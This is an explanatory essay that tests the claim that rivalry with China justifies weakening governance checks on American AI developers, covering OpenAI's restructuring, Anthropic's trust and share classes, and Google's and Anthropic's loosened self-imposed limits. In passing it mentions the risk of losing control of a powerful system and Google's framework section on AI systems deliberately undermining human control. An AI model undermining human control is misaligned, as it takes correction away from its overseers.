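# Rivalry with China as an argument against governance checks on American AI companies

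## What the claim says and which company checks it targets

The rivalry argument is the claim that American AI companies should face weaker governance checks because the checks help Chinese competitors. The reasoning runs as follows. The United States and China are both trying to build the most capable AI. Chinese developers have their government's support, and no charity or trust oversees their managers. Some American developers do have such a body, which can slow the company down or replace its leaders. Any delay it causes helps the Chinese side, and a Chinese win would be worse than anything the charity or trust exists to prevent. The charity or trust should therefore lose some or all of its power.

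A check, in this sense, is a power to appoint, remove, delay or overrule a company's managers or ordinary investors, held by someone who is neither. A safety policy that managers write and can rewrite is not a check, because nobody else holds the power. A law is not a check either, because it binds a company from outside, whatever the company's charter contains. The companies at issue are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The two with the best-known checks are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

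OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Delaware law also requires the directors to weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects (Frazier, 2025, *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*). PBC status alone is not a check on a company, because it changes what directors must consider but not who chooses them. At both companies, someone other than the investors chooses most or all of the directors.

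### OpenAI: a charity and its safety committee

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and adopted its present structure on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, and can replace directors at any time. Special voting rights that no other shareholder has give the Foundation this control, even though it held 26% of the company when the restructuring closed. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

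Only the OpenAI Foundation can appoint directors, but a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove them, according to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had fought OpenAI's original plan. The other shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Given the stakes held when the restructuring closed, removing directors this way would be hard against the Foundation's wishes. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation's shares count towards the total, it would take about nine-tenths of the other shareholders' votes, including Microsoft's.

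The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board is the part of the structure that bears directly on products. It oversees safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had to decide whether to oppose the restructuring, wrote the committee's powers into their agreements with the company. The committee can require mitigation measures on safety and security grounds, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where the applicable risk thresholds would allow the release. The wording is less clear about whether it could stop a training run, since its oversight covers development but the strongest measure named is a halt to release.

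Under a related rule, the company's own directors must consider only the charitable mission, not shareholders' interests, on safety and security questions. On other matters they may balance the two. Not For Private Gain criticized the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where commercial interests and the mission might also conflict.

The committee's independence in a dispute is harder to judge. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors, including Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, also sit on the board of OpenAI Group. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, sits only on the Foundation's board and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. In 2026, the Foundation gave the same position on the two boards to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who also joined the committee. But it placed David Vélez, the head of Nubank, and Robin Vince, the head of BNY, on both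 boards when they became directors.

Not For Private Gain argued that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire would be close to meaningless. It also raised the concern that the Foundation's warrant could incline the committee towards speed by offering a large reward for growth. The warrant gives the Foundation a right to more shares if OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The agreements carry forward the committee's earlier powers, which apparently appear in a September 2024 document that is not public.

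On the campaign's reading, the two state attorneys general could still intervene if the committee let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons. OpenAI must also give them 21 days' notice of any transaction that narrows the Foundation's rights over the company. Anyone who wants to remove the committee's veto because of China therefore has to deal with both attorneys general as well as OpenAI's boards.

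### Anthropic: a trust that elects directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees without a financial stake in the company. Under the original plan, set out in Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, five trustees would select and remove a portion of the board that would grow to a majority. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), the company's outside counsel, described the same plan in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. When Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority.

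Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company now has five classes of stock, which separate voting power from financial stake. The terms below come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the sale.

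| Class | Main holder | What the holder can vote on | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board; generally nothing else | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders | General shareholder matters, with 50.1% of the votes, including elections for the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
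| A | Public investors, among others | General shareholder matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and public shareholders cannot outvote either the Trust or the founders, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports.

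None of these voting rights gives power over a model release. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds that the Trust cannot even dismiss the chief executive directly under the powers in the prospectus. Libnanews's *Anthropic*, citing the final prospectus, reports that the Trust appoints directors and gives advice, while the board keeps control of strategy. "Trust veto" is therefore the wrong phrase for the Trust's power over directors. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, does have power over releases.

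The Trust could still delay a model, but only indirectly. The trustees would elect or remove directors, the new majority would instruct or replace the chief executive, and the chief executive would hold back the model. If the sitting directors already agreed with the trustees, the first step would be unnecessary and the rest could be quick. Otherwise, the trustees would first have to find new directors. Either way, someone who blames the Trust for a late model needs to identify a decision by the board.

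Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members as Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. OpenAI's committee belongs instead to the charity above the company.

The founders also hold considerable power. Each of the seven has one vote on how Founder LLC uses its share, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, does not control 50.1% alone. If the founders cannot form a majority, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A holders. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who read the filing closely, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. KSL adds that Anthropic is using an exemption in Nasdaq's rules to seat Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that handles board nominations and governance.

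The Trust's position would be stronger after the founders left. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins. When it ends, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment, subject to conditions in the prospectus. Ordinary shareholders would then elect the minority of directors, and the Trust would still elect the majority. For now, the Trust chooses most of the board, and the founders decide most other shareholder votes.

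### Meta and xAI: founders in control

Meta and xAI, by contrast, each have one founder in control. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes. Elon Musk's xAI is now part of SpaceX, which Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, calls a "rocket-and-AI company". No charity or trust appoints either company's directors.

Anthropic, like these companies, uses special share classes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, traces part of Anthropic's design to theirs. The companies differ in how many people hold the power and whether anyone else has a say over the board. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* contrasts SpaceX's public offering, which concentrated power in Musk, with Anthropic's plan to spread it among seven founders.

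The same article gives an example of what investors can do without a check on the founder. Activist shareholders tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company pushed back. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the concerns. The activists could put the matter on the agenda, but they could not make Zuckerberg act. Similarly, the founder, his managers, a court or a government could stop a risky AI release, but no independent body inside the company could.

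Comparing Meta and xAI with OpenAI and Anthropic is one way to test the rivalry argument. All four face the same Chinese competitors, but Meta and xAI lack the checks that supposedly hold American companies back.

### The argument in five premises

People seldom state the rivalry argument in full. To support its conclusion, it needs all of the following:

1. China is in the same contest, and close enough for delay to matter.
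2. Its developers are state-backed and face no comparable checks.
3. The checks cost American developers real money or time.
4. No better means would protect the lead.
5. Falling behind is worse than what the checks prevent.

Premise 1, that China is close, concerns the lead, meaning how many months or years the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones on a stated measure. The choice of measure matters because a country can trail on difficult tests and still win users, for instance with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. The effect of a delay depends on the length of the lead. To use two invented figures, a committee that held a model for a month would change little if the lead were five years, but would use up an eighth of the lead if it were eight months. Repeated holds add up if the next model has to wait for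 each review. If engineers keep working on the next model during the review, each release comes a month late but the gap does not keep shrinking.

Premise 2 claims that Chinese developers are state-backed and that they lack comparable checks, and one claim could be true without the other. A state-backed company receives money, computing power, contracts or protection from a government, but the state does not necessarily own or direct it. A Chinese company may have no charity above it and still answer to officials who can overrule its managers. Those officials would hold a check as defined here, even if they used it for purposes very different from those of Anthropic's trustees.

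Premise 3, that the checks are costly, could be true in at least four ways:

- Capital could become dearer, because investors who cannot outvote a trust or a charity may pay less for their shares.
- Decisions could become slower, because a committee with the power to halt a release needs time to examine it.
- Staff could leave, because some would rather work where no outside body can hold up their models or reduce the value of their shares.
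- The company could refuse government work, because directors with a public purpose to uphold may reject uses that a government customer wants.

Each of these is possible, but that alone doesn't establish any of them. In May 2025, before OpenAI had settled its structure, Frazier wrote that the choice might affect investor interest, employees' willingness to stay and spending on computing power, but he did not estimate how much. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has warned its own investors that its governance may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests. A company has legal reasons to list every such risk before it sells shares, so the warning is weak evidence of an actual loss. On government work, Moran reports that Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon in 2026 over military-use agreements, but does not attribute the dispute to the Trust. Managers can turn down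 a contract for their own reasons, so a check has harmed the company only if they would have decided otherwise without it.

A check that delays one company also doesn't necessarily reduce the American lead over China, which depends on whichever American developer is in front. If OpenAI's committee held back a model for two months while Google or Anthropic had an equally capable one on sale, OpenAI would lose customers but the American lead would be unchanged. The lead would shrink only if the delayed company was ahead of every other American developer, or if the delay spread to the others.

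Judging premise 4, that there is no better means, requires comparing weaker checks with other ways to protect the lead. A government could restrict exports of advanced chips, help companies guard their models against theft, or pay for more computing power. Someone who favours weakening the checks would have to show not only that the lead is worth having, but also that these measures are insufficient or have worse drawbacks than giving up the safeguard.

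Premise 5 is partly a value judgement, and its force depends on which danger the speaker has in mind. It matters a great deal who builds powerful AI first if the fear is that an authoritarian government will use it against its own people or its neighbours. Another fear is that developers will lose control of a powerful system. An American system that escapes control is no better than a Chinese one, and removing a veto over releases could make that outcome more likely. A company's leaders may hold both fears. Anthropic created the Trust, and KSL notes that it has also long voiced concern about AI falling into authoritarian hands.

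OpenAI's founding commitments further complicate premise 5. Its Charter promises that if another project is close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help. The attorneys general required the restructured company to adopt the Charter as its principles, although Not For Private Gain points out that the promise is not in the certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding. Coming second is therefore not automatically a failure by OpenAI's own standards. The rivalry argument applies to OpenAI only if a leading Chinese project would not meet the Charter's conditions on values and safety. Many people would readily accept that it would not, but the project's nationality alone does not establish this.

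### Two arguments that sound similar

The domestic-competition argument is that a check handicaps a company against other American companies. For example, investors might prefer Meta to Anthropic because no trust can replace Meta's directors. This would hurt Anthropic even if it had no Chinese competitors.

The two arguments lead to different remedies. If every American developer accepted the same check, it would no longer handicap any of them against the others, but it would make the problem of competing with China worse by burdening the whole American industry. This difference matters for proposals to slow down together, such as Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay urging the global industry to slow AI development so that safety work could catch up. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's later filing as saying that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the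 industry does. An agreement among American companies could meet that condition if the worry is about OpenAI and Google, but Chinese companies would have to join if the worry is about China.

Opposition to regulation instead targets rules that legislators or officials impose by law. A person can oppose those rules while approving of a trust that a company set up voluntarily, or the reverse. Frazier objects to leaving oversight of AI companies to state attorneys general, because a patchwork of state rules leaves companies and investors uncertain. He proposes a federal charter under which a single authority, such as Congress, would approve the structure of each frontier developer. That would reduce state law and might tighten control of company structure. His argument does not mention China.

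OpenAI does not fit neatly into this distinction, because state officials helped write the powers of its safety committee. Critics of the committee may be objecting to a check inside the company, to the officials who insisted on it, or to both.

### A test for telling them apart

A speaker is relying on rivalry with China when the stated reason would not hold if China had no AI industry. If the reason would still hold, it doesn't depend on the rivalry, however often the speaker mentions China. The other question is whether the speaker wants to weaken a check inside a company or a law.

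The three statements below are invented for illustration.

Invented statement A is an example of the rivalry argument: "The safety committee should not be able to halt our next model, because a two-month halt could let a state-backed Chinese company get there first." It targets a check inside a company, the safety committee's power to halt a model. The reason it gives depends on there being a Chinese AI industry.

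Invented statement B is "Unless we end the trust's power over our board, investors will take their money to competitors in California, and America can't afford that with China racing ahead." By this reasoning, the investors would leave for California even if China were not competing. The reference to China makes the loss sound more serious, but this is the domestic-competition argument.

Invented statement C is "Congress should override state AI laws, because fifty rulebooks would bury young companies in paperwork and hand the future to Beijing." The paperwork would be just as heavy if China had no AI companies. The statement targets state laws, so it is an argument against regulation and has no bearing on whether OpenAI's Foundation should control OpenAI.

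Real statements are often less clear-cut. A speaker may oppose a law purely because of China. That reason fails the test in the same way as statement A, but it counts against a private check only if the speaker also shows that the check would slow companies down as the law would. Other speakers give two reasons together, and each needs testing separately. The test also doesn't measure sincerity. An executive who is really worried about another American company can still give a reason that depends entirely on China, and that reason may be sound.

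## How OpenAI argued for its restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI planned to end its charity's control of the business, but the restructuring it completed in October 2025 kept that control. The company explained its reasons in a series of posts and letters, which had little overlap with the policy papers it published over the same period warning about China. Its stated reasons for restructuring were mostly about money and did not depend on competition with China.

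The dispute over control began in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board used its power over the company to fire Sam Altman, who soon returned. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* recounts that Altman threatened to rebuild OpenAI inside Microsoft, and that 90% of the staff signed in support. Investors reportedly did not want to leave control with a board that could do this again, and in 2024 the company began planning to end the board's control.

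### December 2024: the argument from capital

OpenAI (2024) made its public case on 27 December in *Why OpenAI's Structure Must Evolve to Advance Our Mission*, starting with the cost of computing. In its early years as a charity, OpenAI raised $137 million in cash, along with computing credits and discounts from Amazon, Google and Microsoft's Azure. By 2019 it estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, far more than donors would give. It therefore created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could earn from it.

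By late 2024, OpenAI considered even that arrangement too small. Major companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, which OpenAI took as a sign of how much it would need. It wrote that investors wanted to back the company but, at this scale, "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a PBC with ordinary shares. The PBC would "run and control" the business, while the nonprofit would hold shares and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Ordinary shares would have changed what investors got for their money, but the transfer of control would have removed the nonprofit's check on the business. The post justifies both changes by the need for capital, without explaining why investors who wanted ordinary shares also needed the nonprofit to give up control.

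OpenAI also gave two smaller reasons for restructuring. Under the existing structure, the board could not directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission, and the nonprofit could not easily do more than control the company. Both complaints are about how the organisation worked and don't depend on who its competitors were.

OpenAI did not mention China in the post. It wrote of raising money on "conventional terms like others in this space", which is close to the domestic-competition argument. It also described competition as a good thing and took some of the credit for creating it. Even without competitors, OpenAI would have had to pay for computing, though it could have spent the money more slowly.

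### The $175 billion that might go to China

OpenAI made an argument about capital and China in other papers. In a November 2024 paper on infrastructure, OpenAI (2024) wrote that American-backed projects would help attract an estimated $175 billion in global funds that would otherwise flow to Chinese-backed projects. On 13 January 2025, 17 days after the post on its structure, OpenAI (2025) made the same point in *OpenAI's Economic Blueprint*, writing that if the United States did not attract the funds, "they will flow to China-backed projects" and strengthen the Chinese Communist Party's influence. OpenAI repeated the claim in the February edition, *AI in America* (2025).

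Someone who read the December post and the January blueprint together could build a rivalry argument out of them:

1. Nonprofit control puts investors off OpenAI.
2. Money that American AI projects fail to attract goes to Chinese ones.
3. Nonprofit control therefore sends money to China.

OpenAI published versions of both premises but did not draw the conclusion in either text. The January post doesn't discuss the company's own structure.

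The conclusion also doesn't follow, because the December post was about funding for one company, while the blueprint was about funding for a whole country. An investor who dislikes OpenAI's nonprofit control can buy shares in Google's parent company or invest in xAI, and the capital stays in American AI. Nonprofit control would send money to China only if enough investors were unwilling to back any American AI company except OpenAI. That could happen if OpenAI offered something its American competitors couldn't match, but someone would have to show that it does.

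The second premise is also weaker than it looks, because a fund that does not invest in American AI could pay for data centres in Europe or the Gulf, or put the money into something other than AI. The November paper and the blueprint both treat China as the only other destination.

OpenAI used the $175 billion figure to ask for infrastructure and nationwide rules. By the test in the previous section, the warning about China is a reason that depends on the rivalry, but it concerns public policy, not who should appoint OpenAI's directors.

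### April 2025: the opponents' reply

The campaign Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. Its open letter, *Not for Private Gain* (2025), had the support of more than 30 experts, including nine former OpenAI employees (Goldman, 2025). The signatories based their case on the charity's articles of incorporation, which commit it to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Building AGI is one way to pursue that purpose. They quoted Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to the same effect: "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI."

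If they are right, the risk of falling behind is not enough by itself to justify changing the structure. OpenAI would also have to show that humanity would be worse off if another company developed AGI first, whether that company was Google or one in Beijing.

OpenAI's founders once made that case about Google. In a 2015 message that the letter reproduces, Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit. The founders objected to Google because it answered to shareholders. They used competition with an American company as a reason to put a charity in charge, whereas people who cite rivalry with China now treat the charity as a handicap.

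The letter also contrasts OpenAI's new position with its earlier promises. When OpenAI created the for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it wrote that it was committed to its mission "regardless of how the world evolves". In May 2023 Altman told Congress that the unusual structure kept OpenAI focused on its long-term mission, and he listed nonprofit control first among the safeguards. The signatories asked why safeguards that were important in 2023 had become obstacles in 2024. A larger computing bill is one possible answer, but OpenAI had already cited its need for capital as the reason for the 2019 structure and had designed the safeguards with that need in mind.

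OpenAI's best defence is its Charter's claim that the company has to be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI affects society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. A charity has little influence over AGI if nobody uses the company it controls. The signatories replied, in effect, that no amount of money would serve the charity's purpose better than control over one of the world's leading AI companies. Their reply is persuasive as long as the company stays among the leaders. The disagreement is therefore a factual one about whether OpenAI could raise enough money with the charity in control.

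One version of the China argument would meet the signatories' standard. If an authoritarian state built AGI first and used it to control people, AGI would not benefit all of humanity, and the charity would have failed in its purpose. On that reasoning, the company's directors could reasonably treat a Chinese lead as a threat to the mission. OpenAI did not make this argument in the December post. If it had, it would still have needed to explain why the charity's own board was the wrong body to weigh the threat.

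The December plan would have changed the duties of the directors who weigh competition with China. Under the old structure, the nonprofit's directors owed a duty to the public, and the attorneys general could enforce it. Under the plan, the PBC's directors would have balanced the mission against shareholders' interests, and only shareholders could have sued over how they did so. According to the letter, those shareholders would have strong financial reasons to push the balance away from the public benefit. A board deciding whether to delay for safety despite a Chinese competitor would therefore have answered to people who stood to profit from moving faster.

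### May 2025: the company keeps nonprofit control

On 5 May OpenAI dropped the plan to remove the charity's control (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI (2025) published Altman's letter to employees in *Evolving OpenAI's Structure*. Altman and Bret Taylor, the chair of the board, attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general.

The for-profit subsidiary would still become a PBC with ordinary shares. Altman again gave money as the main reason. He said OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars, and might eventually need trillions, to serve everyone who wanted to use its tools. He also said it was already limiting use because it lacked computing power. The cap on investors' profits, he added, had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but no longer did "in a world of many great AGI companies". The two other AGI developers he named were Anthropic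 and xAI, both American.

The remark about many companies is an argument from competition. Those companies could include Chinese ones, but two or three strong American developers would be enough to make the remark true. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the 2019 promise, because an increase in competition is one way the world can evolve. The profit cap, however, limited what investors could earn without giving anyone power over the managers, so it was not itself a check.

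Only one sentence in the letter is about geopolitics: "We want to make sure democratic AI wins over authoritarian AI." Altman placed it at the end of a passage on safety, and he did not name China. Earlier in the letter, he used "democratic AI" to mean that everyone has access to powerful tools and a great deal of freedom in using them. He contrasted this with an early view at OpenAI that only a few trusted people should have AI. In that sense, the opposite of democratic AI is AI that a small group in any country keeps to itself.

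The January blueprint gives "democratic AI" a more political meaning that includes free markets and preventing governments from using AI to control their citizens or threaten other states. It also names the Chinese Communist Party. Someone who had read it would probably take "authoritarian AI" in Altman's letter as a reference to China.

Even so, Altman's sentence states a goal, that democratic AI should win, and gives no reason for weakening a check. He didn't connect that goal to the nonprofit's powers, and he announced in the same letter that the nonprofit would keep control, including power over the board. Anyone who cites OpenAI in support of the rivalry argument has to account for this.

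One possible reply is that he could accept the charity's control because the new version was weaker. Obsolete makes a case for this. Under the old operating agreement, the company's duty to its mission came before any obligation to make a profit. The directors of a PBC must balance the two, and the nonprofit's power to dismiss them doesn't change their duties in office. SoftBank had a right to take back $10 billion of its investment if the restructuring failed, yet its finance chief told investors that for SoftBank "nothing has really changed". If SoftBank's view was typical, investors cared more about ordinary shares and directors who could consider their interests than about who appointed those directors.

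### The letter to California's attorney general

Ten days after the reversal, OpenAI's lawyers sent a 13-page letter to Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. Obsolete obtained the letter and published an account of it. The lawyers claimed in it that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of the company's unusual governance. This claim is more specific than anything in the December post.

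Obsolete points out that Bloomberg had reported OpenAI's October 2024 round as oversubscribed, meaning investors offered more money than the company was taking. Both reports could be true, since some investors can decline a round that others want to join. If so, the investors who declined did not stop OpenAI from raising what it sought in that round, though they might have affected the price or the terms.

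Among competitors, the letter focuses most on Elon Musk, whose name appears nearly 20 times. The lawyers said that arguments against the restructuring echoed competitors "who stand to gain from its downfall". Musk owned xAI, and Meta had joined his lawsuit against OpenAI. The campaign behind *Not for Private Gain* answered that none of its signatories worked for an OpenAI competitor and that it had taken no money from one. The lawyers' complaint concerned American competitors and attacked the critics' motives, which don't determine whether the critics were right about charity law.

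Obsolete's account of the letter includes no argument about China, but it covers only parts of the text. The omission is therefore weaker evidence than the absence of China from the December post. Still, a warning that nonprofit control was helping Beijing would have been striking enough for a reporter to mention.

The setting may explain why OpenAI left China out. Attorneys general supervise charities, and Bonta had to consider whether the restructuring protected a charitable purpose. That purpose concerns humanity as a whole, so American leadership in AI would not obviously have answered his question. OpenAI's leaders may have worried a great deal about China but judged that this was the wrong audience. The documents show which reasons the company chose to give, but not whether it held others privately or raised them in meetings.

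The lawyers also told Bonta that the nonprofit's board would be able to dismiss the PBC's directors, a point that OpenAI's May announcement had left open. Tyler Whitmer of Not For Private Gain welcomed this but called it "a far cry" from the direct control that the nonprofit already had. One former employee told Obsolete that the board was packed with Altman's loyalists. If that opinion is right, the board might not use its power in a dispute.

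### What the attorneys general obtained

In September 2025, *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control of OpenAI and receive a stake worth more than $100 billion. When the restructuring closed on 28 October, OpenAI valued the stake at about $130 billion. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) said that the company had made several changes after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general, and that these changes had made OpenAI better.

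The completed structure differs from both the old one and the December plan.

| | Before the restructuring | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control of the business | The nonprofit's board | The PBC, without nonprofit control | The PBC, whose directors the OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove |
| Duty of those in charge | Mission ahead of profit | Balance the mission with shareholders' and others' interests | Mission alone on safety and security; a balance on other matters |
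| What investors hold | A share of profits, up to a cap | Ordinary shares | Ordinary shares |
| The nonprofit's work | Mainly controlling the company | Charitable programmes | Controlling the company and funding charitable programmes |

This, together with the safety committee's veto over releases and the other terms of the agreements with the attorneys general, is a stronger check than the December plan offered. That plan would have made the nonprofit mainly a large shareholder with charitable programmes. Compared with the old structure, the result is mixed. The restructuring removed both the rule that the mission always comes before profit and the cap on investors' returns.

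OpenAI got the ordinary shares it had asked for, and a charity chooses its directors. The December plan had presented ordinary shares and the end of nonprofit control as one package, but the company was able to issue the shares without ending that control. The charity's control may still have cost OpenAI money, because investors might have paid more for shares in a company without it.

Taylor did not mention China in the October announcement. His only reference to international affairs was a hope that OpenAI would help with "strengthening global cooperation and resilience". But in a September 2025 paper on infrastructure, OpenAI (2025) contrasted the American system with authoritarian ones in which party leaders order state banks to release capital and command the building of factories. As in the previous winter, OpenAI used this kind of argument when it wrote about energy and construction,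 but not when it explained who should control the company.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, had sued to block the restructuring, arguing that the nonprofit was abandoning its charitable purpose. In March 2025 the court refused to halt the conversion while the case went on. OpenAI later countersued. The case ended in May 2026 with a verdict that Musk had brought his claims too late.

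The verdict did not decide the merits, so it left open whether ending nonprofit control would have betrayed the charity's purpose and whether a threat from a foreign competitor could justify doing so. OpenAI's supporters therefore can't cite it as approval of the original plan. The limits on the company come from its agreements with the attorneys general, which don't depend on Musk winning.

The lawsuit was also a dispute between American competitors. Musk ran a company that would benefit if OpenAI did badly, and OpenAI emphasized this, an argument that did not depend on Chinese competition.

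### The reported "AGI Manhattan Project" claim of 2017

A month before the verdict, the New Yorker published "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The article contains the most direct allegation that OpenAI's leaders used fear of China to get something for the company. Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discussed its national security findings in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*.

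According to the article, as summarised in Futurism's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan*, Altman began telling American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. When officials asked for his source, he answered, "I've heard things." One official who looked into the claim concluded that it "was just being used as a sales pitch". *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that the intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme.

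Futurism writes that the official thought Altman had made the whole thing up. The quoted words describe only what the official believed Altman was using the claim for, and Altman could have been repeating a rumour he believed. But if the account is accurate, he asked for a very large sum based on a claim for which he offered officials no usable source.

Altman called the New Yorker profile "incendiary" in a long public statement, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. He wrote it just after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his home. His judgement is of the article as a whole and doesn't settle what he told officials in 2017.

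The New Yorker also described a "countries plan" from the same year. Brockman reportedly considered playing governments, including those of China and Russia, against one another, for example by starting a bidding war for OpenAI's technology. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, compared the plan to a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation has to fund the company because not funding it becomes dangerous. OpenAI disputes this account and says the discussions were about ways to encourage cooperation between nations. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, The New Yorker says it reviewed documents from the time and maintains that the plan was real and popular with executives. OpenAI dropped the plan after some employees talked of quitting.

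These reports are a reason to ask for evidence when an AI company warns about a Chinese programme, especially if it wants money. They do not show that Chinese AI is weak today, because a claim that lacked evidence in 2017 could have become true since. Altman was reportedly asking the government to fund OpenAI's work, and he gave as his reason a Chinese project that may not have existed. He was not using rivalry with China to argue against governance checks, since OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit in 2017, with no outside shareholders and no profit cap to remove.

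## How Anthropic and Google explained loosening their own limits

In February 2025 Google relaxed a limit it had placed on itself, and Anthropic relaxed one of its own in February 2026. Google justified its change by saying that democracies should lead in a global contest, which is close to the rivalry argument. Anthropic wrote about competitors in general, and neither company named China.

A limit that a company sets for itself can partly restrain it as a governance check would, though it is not a check in the strict sense. A company that has publicly promised not to train a dangerous model risks its reputation if it goes ahead, and its staff may object. But a company can drop its own promise more easily than it can escape an outside body's power. OpenAI had to satisfy two attorneys general before it could restructure, whereas Google and Anthropic could change their policies without any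 official's consent.

### Google's list of uses it would not pursue

Google first published its AI Principles in 2018. Its *AI Principles 2023 Progress Update* calls them an ethics charter meant to "hold ourselves accountable". They listed uses that Google promised to avoid, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Design Principles FTW's *Google AI Principles*, a copy from February 2024, still includes the promise to name "specific application areas we will not pursue".

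In February 2025 Google dropped the list. It now promises to judge each project by whether the benefits substantially outweigh the risks, and to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. A weapons project might pass that assessment, whereas under the old list Google would have rejected it regardless of its benefits.

Google's announcement, *Responsible AI*, gave several reasons: AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, the G7 and other bodies had published their own frameworks, and Google had learned more about the risks. It then described "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said that "democracies should lead in AI development". It added that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other goals. Google presented all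 this as the "backdrop" to its new principles.

The announcement doesn't mention weapons or surveillance, so Google never explained why it had to drop those two bans. Its reasoning was presumably that democracies can't lead without capable armed forces and intelligence agencies, and that a company that refuses weapons work can't fully help them. That argument depends on a powerful competitor that is not a democracy, most obviously China. Google's other reasons would hold even if China had no AI industry.

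Even with the steps filled in, this argument differs from the usual one about delay. A ban on weapons work limits who can use a model and for what, but it doesn't slow the training of the next one. The country loses only a supplier that its government could have hired for some jobs. To show that this loss was serious, Google would have had to show that other American companies couldn't do the work.

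Google also tightened some of its rules on the same day, so it evidently did not see global competition as a reason to loosen all of them. It updated its Frontier Safety Framework, which covers severe risks from its most capable models, adding recommendations for stronger security against theft and a section on AI systems that might deliberately undermine human control.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

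Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in September 2023. Anthropic originally promised that if a model reached a stated level of dangerous capability, the company would have matching safeguards in place. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company accepting that it would have to pause training if scaling outstripped its "ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures". The May 2025 edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable.

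Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says that Anthropic "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It also adds requirements to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as public goals rather than hard commitments, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

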